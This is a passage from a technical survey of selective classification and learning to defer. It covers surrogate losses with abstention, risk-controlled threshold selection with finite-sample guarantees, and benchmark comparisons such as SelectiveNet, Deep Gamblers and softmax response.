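Mozannar and Sontag developed the loss for a more general problem, in which the system may defer to an expert who is sometimes wrong. There, the weight 1 − c becomes 1 on examples the expert gets right and 0 on the rest, so the system learns to defer when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right.

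Two methods for deep networks from 2019, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, also train the network to reject, using other losses.

### Guarantees for a fixed family of functions

Mozannar and Sontag wrote that their loss settled the problem Ni and colleagues had left open. But it has no separate rejector, because abstaining is treated as an extra class, chosen when its score is the largest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, therefore treated the question as unanswered. They also gave an example where the extra class is a disadvantage. The inputs fill a disc divided by a straight line. On one side the two labels are equally likely, and on the other a second straight line separates them. A linear predictor and a linear rejector solve this exactly. With three linear scores, the region where the abstain score is highest is generally a wedge between two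 lines, which can't match one side of a single line. More complex score functions remove the problem, so the example matters more for simple models than for large networks.

Mao and colleagues studied losses of the form

ℓ(h, x, y)·e^(αr) + Ψ(c)·e^(−βr),

where ℓ is a classification loss for the predictor h, Ψ is an increasing function and α and β are positive constants. They proved that such a loss can have a useful guarantee only if the lowest expected value of ℓ for each input is a fixed function of 1 − max p_k(x). Cross-entropy fails this condition, because its lowest expected value is the entropy of the posteriors. For an input with posteriors 0.8 and 0.2 this is 0.50. If nine labels share the 0.2 equally, it is 0.94, although the right decision is the same.

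Three other losses do meet the condition. The simplest is the mean absolute error, 1 − q_y. Its expected value is 1 − Σ_k p_k·q_k, which is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most likely label. The lowest value is therefore 1 − max p_k(x). With α = β = 1 and Ψ(c) = c, the expected loss becomes

(1 − max p_k)·e^r + c·e^(−r),

and the best r is ½·ln(c/(1 − max p_k)). This is positive exactly when the probability of error is below c, as Chow's rule requires. So a consistent loss with a separate rejector does exist for any number of classes.

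Mao and colleagues also proved a stronger kind of guarantee. Ordinary consistency compares the trained system with the best of all possible functions, which a particular network may be unable to represent. Their bounds compare it with the best predictor and rejector in the families being trained:

excess true cost + M₁ ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + M₂).

Both excesses are now relative to the best pair in the chosen families. M₁ and M₂ measure how much lower the expected loss would be if the system could pick the best available outputs separately for each input. They are zero if the families contain all functions, but usually not otherwise. For the mean absolute error with K labels, Γ(t) is the larger of 2K√t and K·t. With ten labels and t = 0.0001, the bound is 0.2. This is uninformative at c = 0.2, because a system that always abstains already has an expected loss of 0.2. Another of the three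 losses has Γ(t) = max(2√t, t), which gives 0.02 for the same t.

These losses are hard to train. Optimising the mean absolute error is difficult, another of the three losses isn't convex, and the third doesn't fit the usual softmax outputs. Mao and colleagues therefore also proposed training in two stages. The first stage trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy and then freezes it. The second trains only the rejector, using a loss such as

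1[h(x) ≠ y]·e^r + c·e^(−r),

where the first factor is 1 if the frozen classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the classifier is wrong on x with probability e(x), the best r is ½·ln(c/e(x)), so the system rejects when e(x) is above c. This holds for a poor classifier as well as a good one. In the example with inputs from 0 to 10, freezing the cut at 7 and training a rejector this way would give the rejection region below 4 and the cost of 0.08. The rejector does need examples of the classifier's errors. A network that fits its training set perfectly has none there, so the second stage would need other data.

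The two-stage method also avoids a weakness of the extra-class losses, which are not realizable-consistent. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if, whenever the chosen families contain a system with zero cost, minimising the surrogate within those families finds such a system. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposed a surrogate with this property, but whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense remained unclear. Mao and colleagues proved both properties for their own losses. The property matters less for abstention with a fixed c above zero, where a zero-cost system has to answer every input correctly, than for deferral, where the expert may be right at no cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) took up the same problem for several experts, since earlier deferral losses lacked the property even with one.

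### Results on images, and underfitting

Mao and colleagues compared four losses on three image datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100, and its ten-class counterpart CIFAR-10. The table gives the average true cost over three runs.

| Loss | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Mozannar and Sontag) | 1.61% | 4.48% | 10.40% |
| Extra class (Cao and colleagues) | 2.16% | 3.62% | 14.99% |
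| Separate rejector, trained together (mean absolute error) | 2.22% | 3.64% | 14.99% |
| Separate rejector, trained in two stages | 0.94% | 3.31% | 9.23% |

The two-stage method had the lowest cost on all three. The loss that resolved the theoretical question did no better than the extra-class losses. On CIFAR-100, two quite different losses both ended at 14.99%, with almost no variation between runs. This would happen if both systems abstained on nearly every image, since each abstention costs c regardless of what the network has learned.

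Mao and colleagues left out cross-entropy with a threshold, the method that did best in Ni and colleagues' tests, because Cao and colleagues had found it inferior to the extra-class losses. Ni and colleagues had compared it with one-versus-all losses, which also use a threshold, and with early versions of the separate rejector. None of these had an extra class, so the two findings don't conflict. Neither study tested it against the two-stage method.

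The extra class also changes the network's ideal outputs for easy inputs. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the ideal output for a label that is certain is 1. With the extra class and c = 0.05, it is 1/1.95 = 0.513, and the ideal abstain output is 0.487. The gap is so small that a slight fitting error can turn a clear answer into an abstention, although each such mistake incurs a loss of only 0.05.

The effect is worse when there is also a penalty for consulting an expert who makes mistakes. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, review earlier findings that this penalty makes the classifier underfit, or fail to learn patterns it could otherwise learn. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each option by subtracting its penalty from the highest penalty. Suppose there are 100 labels, consulting the expert adds a penalty of 0.1, and the expert is wrong on an example.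 The penalty is then 1.1 for deferring, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right label, which gives weights of 0 for deferring, 0.1 for each of the 99 wrong labels and 1.1 for the right one. The right label has only 10% of the total weight, so training pushes the network to spread probability almost evenly across the labels. With more labels, the right label's share is even smaller. Narasimhan and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by training the classifier first and then working out when to defer.

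Liu and colleagues found that using several experts causes underfitting even when consulting them carries no penalty. If ten experts are each right 80% of the time, their weights add up to 8 on average, so a label that is certain gets an ideal output of only 1/9. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier with a growing number of simulated experts. Each was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds of dog and 75% of the time on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As experts were added, the accuracy of the classifier fell, and eventually so did that of the whole system, although adding experts should never make the best possible system worse. Their remedy counts only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on each example. The total weight, including the label's, is then at most 2, as with a single expert.

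Mozannar and Sontag's loss is still a common starting point. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) builds on it for experts whose behaviour changes.

### Fixing the cost before training

Most of these losses contain the cost c, so the user has to choose it before training. The hinge loss is the most restrictive, because its ideal scores of −1, 0 and +1 give no information about any other cost. Drawing a risk-coverage curve with 20 different costs would require training 20 classifiers. Ni and colleagues' separate rejectors and Ramaswamy and colleagues' hinge method also need retraining for each cost. In the two-stage method, only the rejector needs retraining.

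In theory, the extra-class loss lets the user choose any threshold, because at its minimum, dividing each label's output by the sum of the label outputs gives the posterior p_k(x). But thresholding these posteriors is the plug-in rule again, and ordinary cross-entropy estimates them without an extra output. Training with c is therefore worthwhile only if the network can't estimate the posteriors well everywhere and does better when training concentrates on the decision at one particular cost.

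*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) replaces the single cost with a limit on the error rate within each class, and trains the classifier to abstain on as few inputs as possible within those limits. It uses surrogates for both the errors and the abstentions, and allows a small margin on the limits because it measures the error rates on a finite sample. This suits a user who can say that a test may miss at most 1% of ill patients but can't assign a cost to a referral. The user must still set the limits before training, and changing one requires retraining.

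## 2017 to 2022: Choosing a threshold for a neural network with a guaranteed error rate

Learning-theory guarantees for noisy labels would need billions of labelled examples for a large neural network. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv avoided this problem by leaving the trained network alone. They took a finished classifier f, attached a confidence score to it, and used labelled examples that the network had not seen in training to choose a threshold. The user names a cap r* on selective risk and a failure probability δ, and the method aims for

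P(R(f, g) > r*) < δ,

where the probability is over the random draw of the held-out examples. As Franc and colleagues point out, this is the bounded-improvement problem with the predictor and the score already given, so only the threshold remains to be found.

Once the network and the threshold are fixed, each accepted example has the same unknown probability of being an error, like a toss of a biased coin. The task is to bound that probability after seeing some tosses, so the number of parameters in the network doesn't matter.

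### Softmax response and dropout

The last layer of a neural classifier produces a raw number z_k for each label k, which the softmax function converts to

q_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Softmax response is the largest q_k. For raw outputs of 4, 2 and 1, the q's are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the softmax response is 0.84. It requires no extra computation. A threshold needs only the ranking of inputs by softmax response, so it doesn't depend on treating these numbers as probabilities, which some researchers had objected to.

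They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani had proposed in 2016 as a measure of uncertainty. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. Here, it stays on in the last fully connected layer while the network classifies the same image many times, with different units off each time. The confidence score is minus the variance of the output for the most probable class, so a prediction that changes a lot between passes gets low confidence.

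On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the two scores had nearly identical risk-coverage curves. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, softmax response was much better, with a selective risk of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for dropout. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore used softmax response in the rest of their experiments, though they knew of no rigorous explanation for why it works.

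### An upper bound from a count of errors

Suppose a threshold accepts n held-out examples and the network gets k of them wrong. The measured selective risk is k/n, but the true rate could be higher if the sample happened to be an easy one. The upper bound b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors in n tosses if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, a count as low as k would have a probability below δ. The bound is therefore wrong only for samples so lucky that they occur with probability less than δ. Statisticians call it the Clopper-Pearson bound, after a paper from 1934.

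With 10 errors in 1,000 accepted examples and δ = 0.001, b is about 2.4%. If the true error rate were 2.4%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 24 errors on average, and only one sample in a thousand would contain 10 or fewer. With more data, the bound gets closer to the measured 1%, falling to about 1.3% for 100 errors in 10,000 examples and 1.1% for 1,000 errors in 100,000.

Simpler formulas give weaker bounds. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured error rate, which gives a bound of 6.9% for 10 errors in 1,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv solved the equation numerically because no tighter bound exists for testing one classifier on one sample.

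The equation also gives the minimum amount of data a user needs. With no errors, it becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, so certifying a 1% error rate at δ = 0.001 takes at least 688 accepted examples, all classified correctly, and certifying 0.1% takes about 6,900.

### Searching for the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, sorts the m held-out examples by confidence and uses binary search to look for the lowest threshold whose bound is below r*. It starts in the middle of the sorted list. If the bound there is below r*, it lowers the threshold to accept more examples, and otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes log₂ m steps, rounded up.

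This invented case uses 1,000 held-out examples, a 5% cap on the error rate and δ = 0.01. The search takes ten steps, each with an allowed failure probability of 0.001.

| Step | Accepted | Errors | Measured risk | Upper bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | accept more |
| 2 | 750 | 24 | 3.2% | 5.7% | accept fewer |
| 3 | 625 | 11 | 1.8% | 4.0% | accept more |
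| 4 | 687 | 16 | 2.3% | 4.7% | accept more |

At step 2, the algorithm rejected the threshold even though its measured risk was 3.2% (24 errors in 750), because a true risk above 5% could still have produced so few errors.

The algorithm divides δ among the steps because a lucky sample could make any of the bounds it calculates too low. If each of L bounds fails with probability δ, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as Lδ. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) notes that the real chance is usually smaller, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same examples, but in its simulations, searching without a correction did not reliably meet the guarantee. The correction raises the bound only slightly: with 5,000 held-out examples there are 13 steps, and the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 goes from 2.4% to 2.8%.

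But the proof has a gap. The binomial bound applies to a threshold chosen without looking at the errors. From step 2 onwards, the search picks its threshold according to the errors it has already counted, while the published proof sketch treats each threshold as if it were fixed. One remedy is to list the candidate thresholds before looking at any held-out labels and divide δ by the length of the list. With 1,001 thresholds, the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 rises only to about 3.4%. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, used such a list for an image classifier, and *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) did the same for written mathematical solutions. The original search is still used, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?*, which applies it to identifying molecules.

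The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried and its bound. The user should check the bound because it can be above r*. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can be far from r* when the score ranks examples badly.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv split each dataset's validation images in half, chose the threshold on one half and measured the results on the other. Each half had about 5,000 images for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet, and δ was 0.001 throughout. They used the standard image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the "top-5" task, the network predicts five classes and is correct if the true class is among them.

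| Task and network | Cap r* | Coverage on test half | Selective risk on test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| ImageNet top-5, VGG-16 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

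The last row shows the main result, a top-5 error of at most 2% on ImageNet, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it classified every image, so abstaining on about a fifth of them cut its error rate to a seventh of that.

The published bounds, however, are lower than those the equation gives. For the headline result, the network made about 269 errors on the roughly 14,845 of 25,000 images that the threshold accepted. With δ = 0.001 divided among 15 steps, the equation gives a bound of about 2.3%, but the published bound is 2.00%. If the true error rate were 2%, the network would make 269 or fewer errors about 5% of the time, so the data support the 2% figure with roughly 95% confidence, not 99.9%. The mismatch is larger for small samples. On CIFAR-100 with a cap of 2%, the network made 12 errors on 1,005 accepted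 images, for which the equation gives 3.1% but the published bound is 1.97%. A real 99.9% guarantee would need stricter thresholds, which would lower coverage below the table's figures.

The selective risk on the test half was below the cap in all 38 combinations of task, network and cap that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported.

### Learn then Test

The 2017 method handles one threshold and one kind of loss, in which an answer is either right or wrong. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extends it by treating the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. The user lists the candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N in advance. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its true risk is above the target α. The p-value is the probability of results at least as good as the observed ones if the true risk were exactly α. For selective classification, this is the earlier binomial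 sum with b set to α. A small p-value is evidence that the setting's true risk is at most α.

The same correction as before keeps every setting whose p-value is below δ/N. The user may choose any of these settings, for example the one with the highest coverage, because they are all safe at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

Fixed sequence testing is a less conservative alternative. The user orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ, so δ doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds. For 10 errors in 1,000 accepted examples, the bound would stay at 2.4% however many thresholds were tested before.

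If the search starts with a very strict threshold, that threshold may accept so few examples that it can't pass even without errors, which ends the search immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images in their ImageNet experiment, which used 5,000 held-out images, a 15% error cap and δ = 0.1.

The method also works for other losses, since the tests need only a p-value. For a loss that can take any value between 0 and 1, the p-value comes from two general inequalities instead of the binomial distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this to limit the share of false labels in a list of objects found in a photograph. They also predicted households' yearly medical spending and abstained where a second model expected a large error.

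A setting can also combine several thresholds to control several risks. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, one threshold determined whether an image was too unlike the training data to classify, and another set how many candidate labels to return for the rest. The system could wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary images, and its label sets had to contain the true label for 99% of the images it kept. A pair of thresholds was accepted only if it passed the tests for both risks. The chosen system rejected more than 99% of shrunken ImageNet images as too unlike the training data, although no guarantee covered that figure.

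### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that return sets of labels containing the true one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to other losses. The guarantee is in expectation:

E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α.

Here L_{n+1} is the loss on one new example and λ̂ is the setting chosen from n labelled ones. The average runs over the draw of the labelled examples as well as the new one. The method picks the least cautious λ for which

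(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where R̂ is the average loss on the n examples and B is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the new example as though it had the worst possible loss. If the average over all n + 1 examples is below α even then, and any of them is equally likely to be the new one, the expected loss on the new one is also at most α.

The guarantee in expectation is weaker than the high-probability guarantee, so it allows more errors on the calibration data. Take a loss of 0 or 1, 1,000 labelled examples and a target of 10%. For a single setting fixed in advance, the high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.1 allows at most 87 errors, while the guarantee in expectation allows 99. Suppose calibration on different samples would produce systems with true error rates of 3%, 4%, 6% and 7%, each equally likely. The average is 5%, so the guarantee in expectation holds at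 5%, but a hospital that calibrates once and uses the result for years has a 50% chance of getting a system with a higher error rate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on gut images, where a network marks pixels that may belong to a polyp and the loss is the share of polyp pixels it misses. With 1,000 labelled images and a target of 10%, the miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The miss rate must have been above 10% in many individual splits, partly because each test set had only 781 images.

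A high-probability guarantee has its own weakness, since it puts no limit on the error rate in the unlucky fraction δ of cases.

The 2022 method requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of the polyp that the network misses meets this requirement, because marking more pixels can't increase it. Selective risk can violate the requirement, since it can rise under a stricter threshold, as it did for the ten predictions in the first section. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when the loss can rise, their method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

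In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) adapted the method to selective classification. The loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and α for abstaining, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss on the labelled data at or below α. The guarantee loosens by an amount β, which depends on how far the threshold can move when one example is left out. The threshold usually moves little if the score ranks answers well. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the data, but this step has not yet been proven valid.

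On ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, β was 0.006. The correction raised accuracy from just below 90% to just above it. Learn then Test at δ = 0.1 was much more conservative, as expected from its stronger guarantee, and its results varied more between samples.

### Limits of the guarantee

These methods all control an average error rate over a population, so they guarantee nothing about a particular input. The average can also be low while the error rate for one group is high. Suppose 2% of the answered inputs come from a group with a 30% error rate, and the rest have an error rate of 0.4%. The overall selective risk is 0.99%, within a cap of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for the group would limit its error rate, but each group then needs its own labelled data. At a cap of 1% and δ = 0.001, that means at least 688 accepted examples per group, even if the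 classifier makes no mistakes on them.

The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same source as the labelled ones. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can raise the error rate while the stated guarantee stays the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed in 2022 that weighting the labelled examples differently can restore a guarantee in expectation, provided the user knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Users often don't know this. Tests on question answering between 2020 and 2022 showed that thresholds can fail badly when the inputs change.

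Trying several models or scores on the same labelled data also weakens the guarantee, unless the user corrects for the number of attempts. Gogulapati compared five confidence scores, each at 21 thresholds and three labelled-sample sizes, and so divided δ = 0.05 by 315.

A cap on risk doesn't ensure useful coverage. If a score orders inputs at random, no threshold can meet a cap below the classifier's overall error rate. Even a good score can fail to meet a cap if data are scarce. With Gogulapati's correction and 250 labelled images, certifying a 5% cap takes at least 171 accepted images with no errors or 220 with one, and two errors are too many even if all 250 are accepted. Two of the five scores, both based on the distance between an image's internal features and those typical of its predicted class, yielded no certified threshold at that size.

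Even with 1,000 labelled images, much of the allowed risk went unused. The best rule for the 5% cap was a threshold on entropy, which measures how widely the softmax outputs are spread over the labels. It accepted 84.8% of the test images with a selective risk of 2.05%. A looser threshold would probably have met the cap too, but the sample was too small to prove it.

A method that can't certify any threshold should return none, as Learn then Test does. *LEC* (2025) points out that a guarantee in expectation is vacuous if the system never answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) observes that Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound covers the selective risk but not the share of inputs the system will answer. An operator can estimate that share without labels, as with Chow's reject rates.

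## 2019 to 2023: Networks trained to decide what to reject

A threshold search starts from a classifier already trained on every example, even though the system will later reject some inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argued that this wastes effort. They gave the analogy of an exam on ten topics in which students answer only five questions of their choice. A student who revises the five easiest topics thoroughly will probably beat one who revises all ten. A network trained for a target coverage φ* could likewise concentrate on the inputs it will answer.

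### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, called heads. The prediction head f produces the label probabilities. The selection head g produces a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 for inputs to answer and close to 0 for inputs to reject. The auxiliary head h also classifies, but only during training.

On m training examples, the measured coverage φ̂ is the average of g(x_i), and the selective loss is

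R̂ = Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)·g(x_i) / Σ g(x_i),

where ℓ is cross-entropy. The network minimises

α·[R̂ + λ·max(0, φ* − φ̂)²] + (1 − α)·L_h,

where L_h is the auxiliary head's average cross-entropy over all m examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32.

Without the squared penalty, the selection head could always lower R̂ by dropping the worst of the examples it still accepted, until almost none were left. Differentiating the loss shows how the penalty prevents this. While coverage is below the target, training raises g(x_i) if

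ℓ_i < R̂ + 2λ·φ̂·(φ* − φ̂)

and lowers it otherwise, where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. With a target of 80%, a shortfall of one percentage point is enough to admit examples whose loss is up to 0.51 above the average.

Each example's influence on the prediction head is proportional to g(x_i), so rejected examples barely affect it. Alone, this would make the network concentrate on a share φ* of the examples early in training, before it had learned useful features, and overfit to the wrong ones. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss trains the shared body on every example.

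The loss contains the target coverage φ*, so each target needs its own training run, and coverage on new inputs still misses the target. With a threshold of 0.5 on g(x), a network trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 accepted 77.3% of the test images, and one trained for 95% accepted 91.0%. Geifman and El-Yaniv adjust the threshold after training so that a share φ* of held-out inputs passes. The adjustment needs no labels, and with 5,000 held-out inputs their formula puts the true coverage within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

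They also used the adjustment to move networks to coverages they weren't trained for. A network trained for 90% coverage and moved to 70% had a selective risk of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for one trained for 70%. The same network moved to 80% had a risk of 0.79%, slightly better than the 0.86% of one trained for 80%, though the difference was within the margin of error. Training a separate network for each coverage therefore mattered mainly when the training and target coverages were far apart.

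### Betting on labels

Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, used a loss that doesn't contain the coverage, so one network serves every coverage. They gave the network an extra output for abstaining, as Mozannar and Sontag did a year later, but took the loss from the theory of gambling. The labels are horses in a race, and the network divides a stake of 1 among the K labels and the abstain output. A bet on the right label pays o times its stake, bets on the others are lost, and the share placed on abstaining comes back unchanged. The network minimises

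−log(o·q_y + q_abstain),

where q_y is the stake on the right label.

The payoff o has the same role as the abstention cost c in Chow's rule. A unit bet on a label with probability p returns o·p on average, while a unit held back returns 1, so betting is better when p is above 1/o. This matches Chow's threshold of 1 − c if o = 1/(1 − c), so a payoff of 1.25 corresponds to c = 0.2. Ziyin and colleagues proved that only payoffs between 1 and K are useful. Below 1, the best strategy is never to bet, and above K it is to bet everything, because equal bets on every label guarantee a profit.

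For payoffs up to 2, the ideal network bets only on the most probable label, and its abstain output is

q_abstain = o·(1 − max p_k)/(o − 1), or 1 if this is larger.

With o = 1.25, this is 0.5 when an input's top label has probability 0.9, and it reaches 1 when that probability falls to 0.8.

When the payoff is above 2, splitting the stake between two equally likely labels returns more than abstaining. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog and the payoff is 2.2. Staking half on each label returns 1.1 whichever is right, while holding the whole stake back returns 1. The ideal abstain output is therefore 0, the same as for an image whose label is certain. The payoff that worked best for Ziyin and colleagues on CIFAR-10 was 2.2, so the abstain output of a network that minimised their loss perfectly would not flag such ties. The largest label output would distinguish the two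 cases, since it is 0.5 for the tie and 1 for the certain image.

Training was also sensitive to the payoff. On CIFAR-10, with payoffs below 6.3, the network learned to abstain on every image unless it first trained with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 passes through the data.

### Labels that move towards the predictions

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, started from the problem of wrong labels in training data. A network usually learns the real pattern first and memorises the wrong labels later, so its early predictions can help to correct them. Each example has a target t, a set of label probabilities that starts with everything on the given label. After 60 passes through the data, each further pass updates the target with the network's current output q:

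t ← 0.9·t + 0.1·q

When they randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the final targets favoured the true label for 94.6% of the training images.

For selective classification, they added an abstain output and used the loss

−t_y·log q_y − (1 − t_y)·log q_abstain,

where t_y is the target's current value for the given label. If the network keeps giving that label a probability of only 0.2, t_y falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten updates, and more than half of the weight is then on abstaining. Mozannar and Sontag's loss puts the same weight, 1 − c, on abstaining for every example. Here the weight depends on how well the network predicts the particular example, so hard or mislabelled images teach it to abstain.

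### Selective risks on CIFAR-10

All three methods used a VGG-16 network. The table gives selective risk, in percent, on the 10,000 test images. The later papers copied the figures for earlier methods.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
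| 85% | 1.78 | 1.43 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The trained methods look clearly better at most coverages. At 90% coverage, the selective risk of self-adaptive training is a third lower than that of softmax response. At 70%, the differences look larger in percentages than they are, because softmax response makes about 29 errors on the 7,000 accepted images and SelectiveNet about 22.

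The top row is the most informative because nothing is rejected at full coverage, so any difference there comes from the classifier. Deep Gamblers makes 67 fewer errors than the ordinary network at full coverage and about 63 fewer at 90% coverage, so its whole advantage was there before it rejected anything. For self-adaptive training, the advantage grows only from 74 errors to about 86. SelectiveNet's figure at full coverage is identical to that of softmax response, probably because both describe the ordinary network, so the table can't show whether SelectiveNet's prediction head was more accurate than that network.

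### The same networks without their selectors

In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. They took networks trained with these methods and, without changing the weights, ranked the inputs by the largest label probability instead of the selection head's output or the abstain output. They then compared the two scores at the same coverage. Because the classifier is identical in both cases, any difference comes from the score.

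Softmax response consistently did better than the learned selectors across datasets and coverages, and it needed no extra computation. Systems trained with the special losses still outperformed those trained the ordinary way, so the gain must have come from the classifier. Ziyin and colleagues had suspected this in 2019, writing that the core of their method was a better internal representation of the images, not the learned rejection score. Garris and Wilson had seen a similar result at NIST in 1992, when a threshold matched or beat their second network. Researchers returned to the question in 2025 and 2026 for language models trained to abstain.

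Feng and colleagues also changed the training. As Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe it, they argued that the extra class can make a network overfit to examples that are easy to classify. They added a term to the loss,

β·H(q), with H(q) = −Σ_k q_k·log q_k,

averaged over the training examples, where β sets its strength. H is the entropy of the outputs. With two labels it is 0.69 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.20 for outputs of 0.95 and 0.05, so the term pushes the network towards decisive predictions. It rewards confidence in wrong answers as much as in right ones, so only tests can show whether it helps. Feng and colleagues reported that this term and softmax response together gave the best results published up to then.

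Label smoothing, a common training method, can make a network more accurate, but *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) found that it makes selective classification worse. Label smoothing moves the same small part of each target from the correct label to the others, whether the image is clear or doubtful. Self-adaptive training also softens the targets, but by an amount that depends on the example.

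### A benchmark on 44 datasets

Earlier comparisons covered at most ten datasets and seven methods, mostly on images. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets from fields such as finance and healthcare. They tuned every method's settings and tested target coverages from 70% to 99%. To average results across easy and hard datasets, they divided each selective error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. The table gives the averages for datasets with more than two classes.

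| Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, average softmax response | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, softmax response | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Learned score, trained on pairs of inputs | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Learned score, trained to predict the loss | 0.256 | 0.256 |

An ensemble of ten separately trained networks, scored by the average of their largest probabilities, ranked first at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it at each one. A single network with softmax response had the second-lowest average error. The ensemble takes about ten times as much training as one network.

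The learned scores in the last two rows, both from Franc and colleagues, were the worst on these datasets. Both methods train the classifier on half of the training data and use the other half to learn where it makes mistakes. The score trained to predict the loss was useless for ranking inputs here, because rejecting more of them didn't lower the relative error at all. On two-class datasets, Deep Gamblers was worst, with 0.564 at 70% coverage against 0.363 for softmax response.

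The results mostly support Feng and colleagues. SelectiveNet with its own selector was significantly worse than the best methods in at least one test, while SelectiveNet with softmax response never was. The evidence for the entropy term is weaker, because SelectiveNet with both the term and softmax response was significantly worse than the best methods at least once. Self-adaptive training performed well with either score.

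Pugnana and colleagues also ran the 2017 search for a guaranteed error rate with each method. The strictest cap they set was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. The ensemble's measured error averaged about a third of that cap, while the measured error of SelectiveNet with the entropy term and softmax response averaged 1.84 times the cap. This may be because the search can return a threshold at which the error exceeds the cap.

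Other problems affected both softmax response and the learned selectors. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the inputs, most methods rejected that class disproportionately. SelectiveNet was the most extreme, and at 70% coverage the rare class's share of its accepted inputs was on average 0.375 times its share of all inputs. If 100 of 1,000 patients were ill, a system with that ratio and coverage would answer for only about 26 of the ill patients and send the other 74 to a doctor. Only two methods, both designed to preserve the ranking between the two classes, avoided this problem.

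They also fed each image classifier pictures made of random pixels, which a good system should reject. No method rejected them all on every dataset. The ensemble with softmax response accepted about 35% of them on average, and on one dataset of tissue images most methods accepted nearly all of them. This fits the earlier distinction between ambiguous and novel inputs, since most of these scores measure only ambiguity.

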